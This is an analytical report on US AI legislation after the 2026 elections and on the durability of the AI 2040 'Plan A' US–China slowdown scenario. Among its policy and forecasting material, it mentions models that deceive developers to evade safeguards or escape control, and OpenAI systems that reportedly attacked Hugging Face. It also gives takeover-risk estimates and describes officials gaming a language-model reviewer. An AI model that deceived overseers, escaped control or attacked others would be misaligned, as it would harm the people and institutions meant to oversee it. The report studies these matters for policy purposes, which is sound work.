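The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make weapons such as biological or cyber weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards.

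If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. Keeping a model off the market for a year would therefore take a provisional order and four final ones in a row (45 + 4 × 90 = 405 days). A company could challenge an order in court, and disobeying one could cost it $10 million a day.

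The FRONTIER Act would be a statute, but its use would still depend on who is president, since the president picks the commerce secretary. One secretary might suspend a model on evidence that the next would dismiss, especially as the bill calls a risk acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. According to the summary, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit a president who wanted to act quickly without the secretary's formal finding, and it could conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

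Supporters of AI safeguards mostly welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted changes. One example is ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but also asked for improvements.

Cantwell's framework resembles the FRONTIER Act but relies more on NIST standards and requires independent audits before a company releases a model. Its list of reportable incidents includes unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so her preferences will affect any bill that reaches the full Senate. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, she told a committee hearing that the federal government must take the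 lead in testing frontier models.

The CLAIM Act draft would instead let people sue. A developer would be liable when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person, such as breaking into a computer. No regulator would have to decide in advance which models were dangerous. But courts act after the harm has happened, and no award of money would make up for a large enough catastrophe.

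The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed the same attack, but the bill might not have covered it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would fit the attack better because they cover loss of control and models used only inside a company.

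Calls for a pause go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants one on the first day of the new Congress, according to MeriTalk. Sanders and Casar's bill would make the length of the pause depend on how quickly Congress and the president set up the new agency, so a president who opposed the agency could prolong the pause, even unintentionally, by delaying appointments. Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, but it still matters because it makes audits and incident reports look moderate.

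### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Most supporters of a national AI law agree on audits and incident reports but disagree about what should happen to state laws. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three. The state's deadline would be void if the federal law barred stricter state rules, but developers would have to meet both deadlines if it allowed them.

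Obernolte and Trahan first proposed broader preemption. Their draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have overridden many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote against the preemption. The FRONTIER Act then limited preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, all three of which Trahan's summary lists as targets.

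On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. The bill would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu, elected by House Democrats to their fourth-ranking post, says he too would reject a federal limit on how strict state laws can be.

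The industry's main argument for a federal AI law that states cannot exceed is cost. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. It estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. That figure is weak evidence because about 94% of it comes from extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

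A better argument against state AI laws is that one state can end up deciding what people everywhere use, because a company can't easily train one frontier model for California and another for Texas. Cato argues that a law passed in Denver or Sacramento could become national policy in practice. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to write a national standard. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress not to override state AI laws.

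The election makes a federal maximum much less likely, and WilmerHale and the National Law Review expect states to keep setting the main rules. But it may make a federal minimum harder to pass. Republicans and AI companies had a reason to accept audits if they got relief from state laws in return. Trahan's revision removes most of that relief, even though Democrats need 11 Republican senators' votes to override a Trump veto.

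States can act on AI while Congress debates. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and they won attorney general's offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general can act on AI under existing consumer protection and privacy laws. WilmerHale reports that the incoming attorney general in Texas plans a 30-day review to find gaps in state law on AI, and that Michigan's has promised rules on AI misuse within 100 days.

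### Three expectations for 2027

Analysts looking at the same result have reached different conclusions about federal AI law.

| Source | Expectation | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hashim | A strong law on frontier models in the first few months of 2027, which Trump might sign | Democrats need few Republicans, industry opposition is softening, and Trump may blame his advisers for the defeat |
| National Law Review | Investigations first, with many bills failing to become law before the 2028 election cycle | The veto, the filibuster and disagreements among Democrats |
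| Cato Institute | A federal stalemate on broad rules, more state laws, and possible agreement on narrow issues | The White House prefers light rules and self-regulation |

Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, including government approval of the most powerful models. Congress can move that fast. In 2024, the TikTok law went from introduction to Biden's signature in seven weeks because leaders attached it to a foreign aid bill. But Biden supported that law, whereas Trump has so far said only that he doesn't mind guardrails, without naming one he would sign. Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead Republican sponsor, hasn't agreed even to Trahan's revision. Hashim's timing is therefore optimistic, although a weaker law with some relief from state rules seems more plausible.

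Congress's record on social media is a discouraging precedent for AI regulation. Platformer's Casey Newton notes that Congress debated rules after 2016 but never passed meaningful ones, leaving regulation mostly to judges and juries.

The National Law Review forecasts gridlock unless there is a major AI incident. After the summer and autumn of 2026, a forecaster shouldn't treat two years without one as likely. The National Law Review also says that Republicans might reconsider their position after a bad election, and cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. With those qualifications, it disagrees with Hashim mainly about speed and how much weight to put on Trump's mood.

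Cato worries mainly about the harm that restrictions could do. It accepts that local communities may reject data centres but opposes the national ban that Sanders wants, because it would slow innovation and involve the federal government in local land use. It also warns that bipartisan eagerness to act could produce chatbot rules that threaten free expression and privacy. Cato sees more promise in a federal privacy law and in limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Like the National Law Review, it expects Congress to agree more easily on narrow subjects than on a general framework.

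AI scenarios are likely to be wrong if they assume that a Democratic Congress will pass a strict federal AI law, or that a Republican president rules one out. *AI 2027* portrays a Congress that asks questions but cannot intervene. The new Congress could have similarly little power over frontier models while still controlling federal spending, investigations and perhaps chip exports.

### Data-centre limits and investment

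According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs told investors on 4 November to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of planned US data-centre capacity. He quotes the estimate from a post on X by the commentator James Pethokoukis, not from the bank's own note, and doesn't explain how the bank calculated it.

Even if the 45% figure is accurate, the affected data centres may be delayed or moved rather than cancelled, so the length of the moratoria and the number of projects that can move matter as much as the figure itself. If a six-month moratorium covered 45% of planned capacity and no company moved its project, the average delay across all planned capacity would be 2.7 months (45% of six months). A two-year moratorium would raise it to almost 11 months.

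*How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that other analysts expect AI capital spending to remain robust in 2027. Both forecasts could be right, because companies can keep buying chips, build where they already have permits, and shift new projects to friendlier states or abroad. Spending would then hold up even as local limits began to delay construction, and the delays would affect computing power later.

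Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion data-centre expansion in Malaysia and suggests that American communities may lose such investment. The announcement is weak evidence that the election had an effect, because companies usually plan projects of that size long in advance. Still, a move abroad would matter for scenarios that track where computing power is. American companies would have about as much of it as before, but more of it would be outside US jurisdiction, in a country covered by the November export rule.

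Some data-centre politics favours construction. The permitting bill that the Senate advanced 73–25 in November would make it easier to build and direct federal energy regulators to protect households from paying for data centres' electricity and power lines. If it passes, it could address the complaint about electricity bills that helped produce some of the moratoria.

### The last weeks of the outgoing Congress

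In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). By early December neither chamber had passed a general bill on frontier models. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ended, but the bill was still in committee in late November.

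Chip export restrictions have a better chance of passing because lawmakers can add them to the annual defence bill. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to replace him as speaker, both support including them, according to Lau and colleagues. A revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and would also ban remote access to them. If Congress passed that language and Trump signed it, only another statute could relax a limit that his administration now sets by rule. As of 23 November, the House version of the defence bill had no comparable provisions, so negotiators would have to add them (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

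Democrats are also arguing about who should write AI laws next year. Jeffries has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it could take issues away from their committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House. On 1 December, his colleagues chose to keep Chuck Schumer as leader over him, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write bills and investigate incidents.

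The FRONTIER Act will lapse with every other unfinished bill on 3 January 2027. Trahan can then introduce her own version without asking Obernolte to amend the old one, and the new House could pass it without any Republican votes.

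## AI 2040: Plan A and agreements that must outlast elections

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and keep to the agreement until 2040. Thomas Larsen led the project, with Daniel Kokotajlo and four other co-authors. They are recommending a course of action, so in their scenario the US government follows it. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that other countries behave as they naturally would, and try to thwart the United States when they have reason to. The scenario therefore closely examines whether Beijing would accept the deal and whether either side could cheat, but mostly assumes that Washington would stay in the deal through two more presidential elections.

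### From the 2028 election to the deal

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the story year by year. In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. The next president has five main options.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
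|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the extra time on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | Gives up part of the American lead for safety, without new regulation | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at close to full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks a worldwide halt | Not estimated | Not estimated separately |

The takeover figures are rough estimates by one co-author, Eli Lifland. The last column gives the range across five co-authors, all of whom think Plan D is the most likely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", a broader outcome. According to his interviewer at Lawfare, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face.

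Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario leaves open who wins the 2028 election but has the winner carry out the AI policy they campaigned on. That is a strong assumption. Britain's Labour government, for example, has still not introduced the binding AI rules it promised in 2024.

It is more plausible that AI will matter in the campaign. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicts anti-AI candidates in both parties. But in a national poll in October 2026, fewer than 1% of voters named AI as the most important issue, so voters' concern about it would have to grow a lot in two years.

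The election could also come too late. The scenario uses Larsen's median date for the full automation of AI research, which was 2030 when the project began. Kokotajlo's median is the end of 2028, about three weeks before the next president takes office. If his estimate is right, there is an even chance that the intelligence explosion starts under Trump, before anyone elected on a promise to prevent it can act.

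In the story's 2029 the new president calls for an end to the race, and China agrees. Its leaders worry about unemployment, unrest and losing control of AI, and they are behind. During the first year:

- owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, declare their major purchases and sales
- each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, until both are confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power
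- all new training stops, while existing models keep serving customers
- most other countries join what becomes known as the Consortium.

Research restarts in 2030 in monitored data centres, where nearly all the work is published, though conversations with chatbots stay private. Each government regulates its own companies. AI systems improve until they match the best human experts in 2035, when the Consortium pauses again to work on making them trustworthy. In 2040, the careful advance resumes towards superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything. In reality, Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

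### What happens if the deal breaks

Kokotajlo acknowledges that the main danger of a slowdown is that computing power keeps accumulating. He guesses that ten times as many chips would make AI research about three times as fast, so a race that resumed after a hundredfold build-up would run about ten times as fast as before the deal.

The scenario's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". New data centres would contain self-destruct switches that either government could use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could easily seize the other's machines, so the owners would destroy them first, leaving both countries with roughly the chips they had in 2029.

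This would make withdrawal extremely expensive. By 2032 the economy is growing by about 50% a year, and fees on computing power and robots fund payments of $45,000 to every American adult, rising to about $1 million by 2035. A president who left the deal in 2033 could lose the data centres that those payments depend on. Few policies in this report would give so many voters so much to lose. But this deterrent depends on the economic growth, and Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that 50% growth in a single year is realistic.

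Severe consequences for leaving the deal can also make a crisis worse. Friedman warns that deliberately making data centres vulnerable could tempt a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. An election could cause such an alarm. If a candidate leading the polls in October 2032 promised to leave the deal, Beijing would have about three months to decide whether to wait for the inauguration.

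A president could also weaken the deal without leaving it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions, although it explains how the two governments would watch and deter each other. The two countries have to raise the limit on AI capabilities together and at the same rate. A new administration that disliked the deal could refuse each proposed increase, or demand increases that China would not accept.

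### What a president cannot do alone

Friedman objects that the United States does not act as a single decision-maker, which he sums up as "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus". This objection applies more strongly to Plan A than to *AI 2027*, because Plan A requires a president to bring private laboratories under control, open American data centres to Chinese inspectors and bind the country for a decade.

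A president probably could not use an executive order to require every AI company to publish its research, so Congress would have to pass a statute. Companies could then sue. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. That compensation could be enormous for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and a judge might suspend the requirement while the case continued.

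The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent for foreign inspections. It lets international inspectors visit private American chemical plants, and if an owner refuses, officials can ask a court for a warrant. But the treaty needed the Senate's consent, which came in 1997. Congress then took another 18 months to pass the law that put it into effect, whereas Plan A allows one year for inspections on both sides.

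The president would also have to choose between a treaty and an executive agreement, which is easier both to sign and to cancel. A treaty needs 67 Senate votes, which would be hard to find on these terms. According to Hamamoto, the countries in the story divide computing power and robots so that the United States gets 35%, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. The AI Futures Project has estimated the current American share of computing power at 75% or more. The United States would own far more chips than it does now, but an opponent could truthfully say that its share had halved. Friedman argues that the concessions most likely to win over Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington.

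A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement points to another gap. If voters are as angry about AI as in the scenario, a candidate could outdo every rival by promising to nationalize the AI companies. Government ownership would remove some of the legal obstacles to publishing their research, but it would also give one person control of all the country's frontier models, which is one of the main things the plan aims to prevent.

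### Domestic rules first

Kokotajlo has conceded part of this criticism. In August he told Lawfare that one of his possible regrets was a plot in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. People who favour a hard line on China usually argue that Washington can't restrict its companies until Beijing restricts Chinese ones. Kokotajlo thinks they have misread the politics, because many Americans want rules whatever China does.

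He also makes a technical argument that slowing American developers should slow Chinese developers, who learn from American models and leaked American methods. This is plausible while China is behind, but becomes less so as Chinese companies do more original research.

On 5 August the project published four tentative options for US law, which Hamamoto describes:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally
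- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety work that companies carry out openly (perhaps 25%)
- a limit on which models may help with AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Kokotajlo proposed that companies cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from about half to roughly 10%.

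Starting with domestic law would help with durability as well as timing. A statute limiting research would remain in force if a later president left the deal with China, and only Congress could repeal it. The president could still decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 could also act before the 2028 campaign, though Trump could veto its bills.

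In another reply to critics who picture a single grand treaty, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the deal would resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Such a network would adapt to new technology better than a fixed text. But it might be less durable, since a new president replaces many of the American officials, and the wartime alliance broke down within a few years of victory.

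### The odds of lasting until 2040

A deal lasting from the start of 2029 to the start of 2040 would span 11 years and two US presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has a 25% chance of withdrawing after each election. The deal's chance of surviving both is then 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. If the deal instead faces a 10% risk of collapse every year, from any cause, its chance of lasting 11 years is 0.9¹¹, or 31%.

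Friedman reports the project's own estimate that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, equivalent to a risk of 6.3% a year.

| Model | Chance that the deal is intact in 2040 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 25% risk after each of two elections | 56% | China, and anything that happens between elections |
| 10% risk each year | 31% | The extra danger around elections, and any change in the risk over time |
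| 6.3% risk each year, from the project's estimate | 49% | The same |

The election model is too optimistic because it leaves out every risk to the deal except elections. Trump reversed his own policy on the H20 chip within four months, and a president could turn against the deal just as quickly after a spying scandal or a clash over Taiwan. China's leadership could also change, since the country will hold party congresses in 2032 and 2037 and Xi Jinping would be 87 in 2040. If China changed leaders once, with a 20% chance that the successor abandoned the deal, the deal's chance of surviving would fall from 56% to 45%.

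The 2032 and 2036 elections also differ from each other. A president who took office in 2029 could run again in 2032 with growth at 50% a year, which would normally make re-election likely. The Constitution would bar that person from running in 2036, so a new president would take office by January 2037. By then, very few Americans have jobs in the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox put the share at 8%, and Kokotajlo told them that existing political factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt". A forecaster can't assume that new parties would keep a deal from 2029.

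The annual model covers every cause of collapse but assumes the risk is the same each year. Real agreements may be most fragile early, before officials and companies have adjusted to them, or late, when one side thinks it can win without them. With a 10% annual risk, the deal has an even chance of lasting about six and a half years, roughly until the scenario's AIs reach the level of top experts. A collapse then would be more dangerous than one in 2030, although the world would have gained six years of safety research.

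Both models also treat each test of the deal as independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks the deal is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 5% risk at each election, or flimsy, with a 45% risk. The average risk is still 25%, but the chance of surviving both elections is 60% (half of 0.95² plus half of 0.55²). A deal that survives 2032 is more likely to be sturdy, which lowers the risk in 2036 to about 20%.

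If the work took one more year, the deal would also have to survive the November 2040 election, and its chance of lasting would fall from 56% to 42%. For the deal to have an 80% chance of lasting until 2040, the risk of it ending could be no more than about 11% at each of the two elections, or 2% a year.

The project's choice between its two favourite plans depends partly on these numbers. Larsen and his co-authors think Plan S, the worldwide halt, might be better than Plan A. They still recommend Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade, with less safety research completed by then. Someone who expected a halt to last 30 years could accept everything else in the scenario and prefer Plan S.

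### Three agreements and their elections

Alexander considers the agreement's collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly. He points out that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A third case is the Paris Agreement on climate change, which the United States has left twice.

| Agreement | Form in US law | How countries check compliance | Support in Congress | Outcome |
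|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | International inspectors in Iran | Majorities in both chambers opposed it | Trump left in May 2018 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Executive agreement | Countries report their emissions and experts review the reports | No vote on joining | US left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| New START, 2010 | Ratified treaty | Up to 18 inspections a year on each side, and exchanges of data | Senate approved it 71–26 | Extended in 2021, suspended by Russia in 2023, expired in February 2026 |

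Barack Obama's successor withdrew the United States from the Iran deal, as its opponents had warned could happen. In March 2015, four months before negotiators finished the deal, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Obama didn't have the Senate votes to make it a treaty. That September, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to advance a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, so the deal survived in Congress.

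Verification did less to protect the Iran nuclear deal than its designers hoped. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. In Iran's case, inspectors repeatedly reported that the country was keeping to the main limits, but Trump still left the deal. He objected mainly that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Even when inspections reassure a government that others are complying, they can't resolve its objections to the terms. Friedman makes the same point about Plan A.

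The Paris Agreement shows how a notice period can delay a withdrawal until after an election. No country could give notice during the first three years, and withdrawal took another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that the US would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The US rejoined within a month of Joe Biden taking office. When Trump left again in 2025, the three-year bar had expired and the exit took one year. If Plan A required four years' notice, an election would always fall between the decision to leave and the departure. The country would remain formally bound during that time, but a president could still stop complying at once, as Trump did with the US emissions target in 2017.

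The Paris Agreement also continued without the United States, because the other members' commitments did not depend on American ones. A slowdown that covers the two leading AI powers could not continue without the United States.

New START is the closest of the three to Plan A because it was a deal between two rivals that let each inspect the other's military sites. Thirteen Republican senators voted for it after Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. No president withdrew from it, although Trump called it a bad deal and its limits applied during parts of both his terms. But the treaty was originally due to expire after ten years, on 5 February 2021, 16 days after Biden took office. Trump's officials had wanted a shorter extension with new conditions. Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed on five more years two days before it was due to expire,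 so a different election result in 2020 might have ended the treaty.

Putin then suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, two years after he had agreed to the extension. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty survived two changes of American president, but Putin, who had stayed in office through both, undermined it.

Three hand-picked agreements aren't enough to estimate a withdrawal rate for Plan A, but they suggest that the 25% figure should vary with the form of the deal. For an executive agreement that most of one party opposed, the estimated risk should be much higher at the first election that party wins. For a treaty with support from both parties, it should be lower. New START also limited weapons that neither side expected to use, whereas Plan A would limit the most valuable technology in the world's largest industry,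 so the temptation to leave would probably be stronger.

### What later governments inherit

A policy that survives an election will be run by people its designers did not choose. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to study this problem in governments that use AI to make administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit or a licence. Its argument partly applies to Plan A, which would create a large and lasting system of automated monitoring and review, although the paper doesn't cover international agreements.

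The model has three stages. First, lawmakers and agencies set up safeguards. Then agencies under pressure to save money adopt AI and decide how widely to use it and how far to standardise the rules for checking it. Finally, a new government inherits the system. With some probability, that government is autocratic and looks for ways to misuse its powers without getting caught.

Many actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. To handle these cases consistently, an agency needs a review procedure that passes some and flags others. Peterson calls the line between passed and flagged cases the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to AI alignment. The more consistent the procedure, the easier it is for an insider to learn which actions will pass.

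Peterson gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. In a traditional agency, the leader has to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively, and some will refuse or talk to the press. If the agency relies on a language model for its reviews, loyal officials can revise a case until the model approves it, then do the same thousands of times, with a plausible justification for each case.

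In the model, better auditing and more standardized rules at first reduce abuse by exposing blatant violations. Beyond a certain point they can increase abuse, because the remaining abuses are the ones that pass review. Later democratic governments may also find the system hard to dismantle once agencies depend on it. Peterson concludes that governments should ask what a hostile successor could do with a system before they build it, not that they should avoid audits or AI. These theoretical results don't show how often such abuse happens.

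The longer a system lasts, the more governments will inherit it. If each new government independently had a 10% chance of acting in bad faith, the chance that at least one of the next two would do so would be 19% (1 − 0.9²). Plan A would leave those governments a register of nearly all the world's AI chips, monitors inside data centres, and regulators with the power to stop a training run.

Kokotajlo's defence against biased regulators is to make every company publish its research, so that outsiders can see when a regulator punishes one firm and spares another that does the same thing. That should expose crude favouritism. It would do less against officials who had learned which decisions looked reasonable, and publishing the standards would help them learn this.

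The scenario's last step would take some choices away from later governments. In 2040, people begin handing institutions and equipment to AIs they have come to trust, until humans can no longer shut everything down. Alexander describes elected leaders still running ordinary policy while AIs control matters such as launching nuclear weapons. The president who approved the first handovers would normally have been elected in November 2036, and later presidents might be unable to reverse the handovers.

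## How forecasters can account for political change

The estimates of whether Plan A would last until 2040 replaced one long-range question with smaller ones about particular elections. A forecaster can treat almost any political assumption in an AI scenario this way, in six steps:

1. List the political assumptions, from who decides to how rival states respond.
2. Date the decisions. Put each one on a calendar next to the elections, ends of terms and ends of legislative sessions that could affect it.
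3. Branch on who governs. Pick the change of government most likely to alter the answer, and define its outcomes so that exactly one of them must happen.
4. Estimate each branch, as though that outcome were already known.
5. Recombine the branches, giving each one the weight of its own probability.
6. Name the events that would force a revision, and write down in advance roughly how far each would move the forecast.

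### A question about testing frontier models

A forecaster might, for example, estimate the probability that a US statute requiring tests of frontier models before release will be in force on 31 December 2029. No such statute exists in December 2026.

The question needs more precise wording. Senator Cantwell's framework would count, because it requires audits before a company releases a model. The FRONTIER Act might not, since its main tools are a yearly audit and a report on each new model. State laws and the White House Accord don't count. "In force" could mean either that a legal duty applies or that the government enforces it, and these differed when Trump declined to enforce the TikTok ban. Here it means only that the duty applies, so whether any tests take place would need a separate forecast.

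Trump can veto bills until 20 January 2029, a little over 11 months before the deadline. Laws often take effect months after they pass, and South Korea's AI law did so almost 13 months after the vote. A testing law signed in June 2029 that took effect a year later would miss the deadline.

The natural branching point is the 2028 presidential election, in which one candidate might promise mandatory tests while the other prefers voluntary commitments. Defining the branches by position is safer than defining them by party, because neither party is united on AI and the nominees are unknown. If both nominees promised mandatory tests, the election would no longer separate the branches, and the forecaster would need a different branching point, perhaps control of the Senate.

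All the probabilities in this example are invented. Candidate A has a 55% chance of winning and B has 45%. The statute has a 60% chance of being in force if A wins and 25% if B wins. The rule for combining them is the law of total probability, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(statute) = P(A) × P(statute | A) + P(B) × P(statute | B)

= 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.33 + 0.1125 = 0.4425, or about 44%.

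The rule works only if the branches don't overlap and cover every possibility. Many published scenarios deliberately don't meet that condition. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, contains five scenarios built from six major uncertainties. They are unsuitable as branches because they are not mutually exclusive. The real future should contain elements of several, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. They also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them.

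The next table moves one input at a time by ten percentage points in each direction.

| Input | Original value | Range tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A wins | 55% | 45–65% | 41–48% |
| Chance of the statute if A wins | 60% | 50–70% | 39–50% |
| Chance of the statute if B wins | 25% | 15–35% | 40–49% |

A ten-point error in the election odds changes the answer by only 3.5 points, less than the same error in either branch. Forecasters can draw on polls and prediction markets to estimate the election odds, but finding out what each winner would do takes much more work.

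The election result would still change the forecast, from 44% to 60% if A wins or to 25% if B wins.

### Checking a branch against the calendar

The 60% looks less reasonable once the forecaster splits it by date. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a testing statute is already in force when the new president takes office, and that such a statute would have a 95% chance of surviving until the end of 2029 under A and a 90% chance under B. This possibility contributes 19 percentage points in A's branch (0.20 × 0.95) and 18 in B's (0.20 × 0.90).

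The rest must come from a new law. To reach 60%, A needs about a 51% chance that a law passes and takes effect in 2029 if none already exists, because 0.80 × 0.51 gives the missing 41 points. B needs only about a 9% chance.

A 51% chance looks too high. Congress passed the TikTok law in seven weeks, but it has never passed a comprehensive AI law, and A would have less than a year. The forecaster could not have found this problem from election forecasts alone. If the forecaster cut the 51% to 25%, A's branch would fall from 60% to 39% and the overall answer from 44% to 33%.

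The same breakdown shows how to update the forecast as events unfold. These figures use the original inputs and exclude the effect of the ten weeks between the election and the inauguration.

| What has happened | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 44% |
| A statute is in force before the 2028 election | 93% |
| No statute by election day | 32% |
| No statute, and A wins | 51% |
| No statute, and B wins | 9% |

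Some events that would force forecasters to revise their forecasts are expected at known times. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due in early February 2027, and candidates will take positions during that year. Other events could come at any time, such as a major AI incident, a court ruling against a state testing law, or Congress overriding a Trump veto. If forecasters write down beforehand how they expect to revise their forecasts after each event, they will find it harder to explain the event away afterwards.

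### How long policies have lasted in the past

The survival rates of 95% and 90% were guesses. Studies of older policies can improve guesses like these, although the most relevant evidence on presidents is about executive orders.

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) examined all the executive orders that US presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates how likely something that has lasted so far is to end in the next period. The data supported her theory that an order's lifespan depends on both its fixed features and the changing political climate. The method suits political forecasting because an order's risk of revocation can jump when a new president takes office.

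*Between Two Fires*, a later study, finds that presidents eventually altered half of all the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. It also finds that presidents are less likely to alter earlier orders when they face a hostile or united Congress, or when much of the public disapproves of them.

The 31% is not the chance that the next president will revoke an order, because it covers orders that were open to revocation for very different lengths of time. An order from 1950 had more than 60 years in which it could be revoked, and one from 2012 had about a year. Many revocations also just remove outdated orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data, and the White House called them obsolete or inactive.

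Counts from a new president's first year are closer to what a forecaster needs. The first three rows show the counts in *Between Two Fires* divided by the number of orders the previous president issued.

| New president | Predecessor's orders revoked | Predecessor's total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 25 | 364 | 7% |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 9 | 291 | 3% |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 11 | 276 | 4% |
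| Donald Trump, first day of 2025 term | Most of 78 documents | 162 | About 40% |

In 2024, a forecaster relying on the first three rows would have given any one of Biden's orders about a 5% chance of revocation within a year. That estimate would have been much too low on average, and even further off for the AI order, which the Republican platform had promised to repeal. The base rate was still a sensible starting point, but the forecaster needed to raise it substantially to account for a published promise. How agencies and the White House draft an order may also affect how long it lasts, but Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* lists this among the subjects that still need research.

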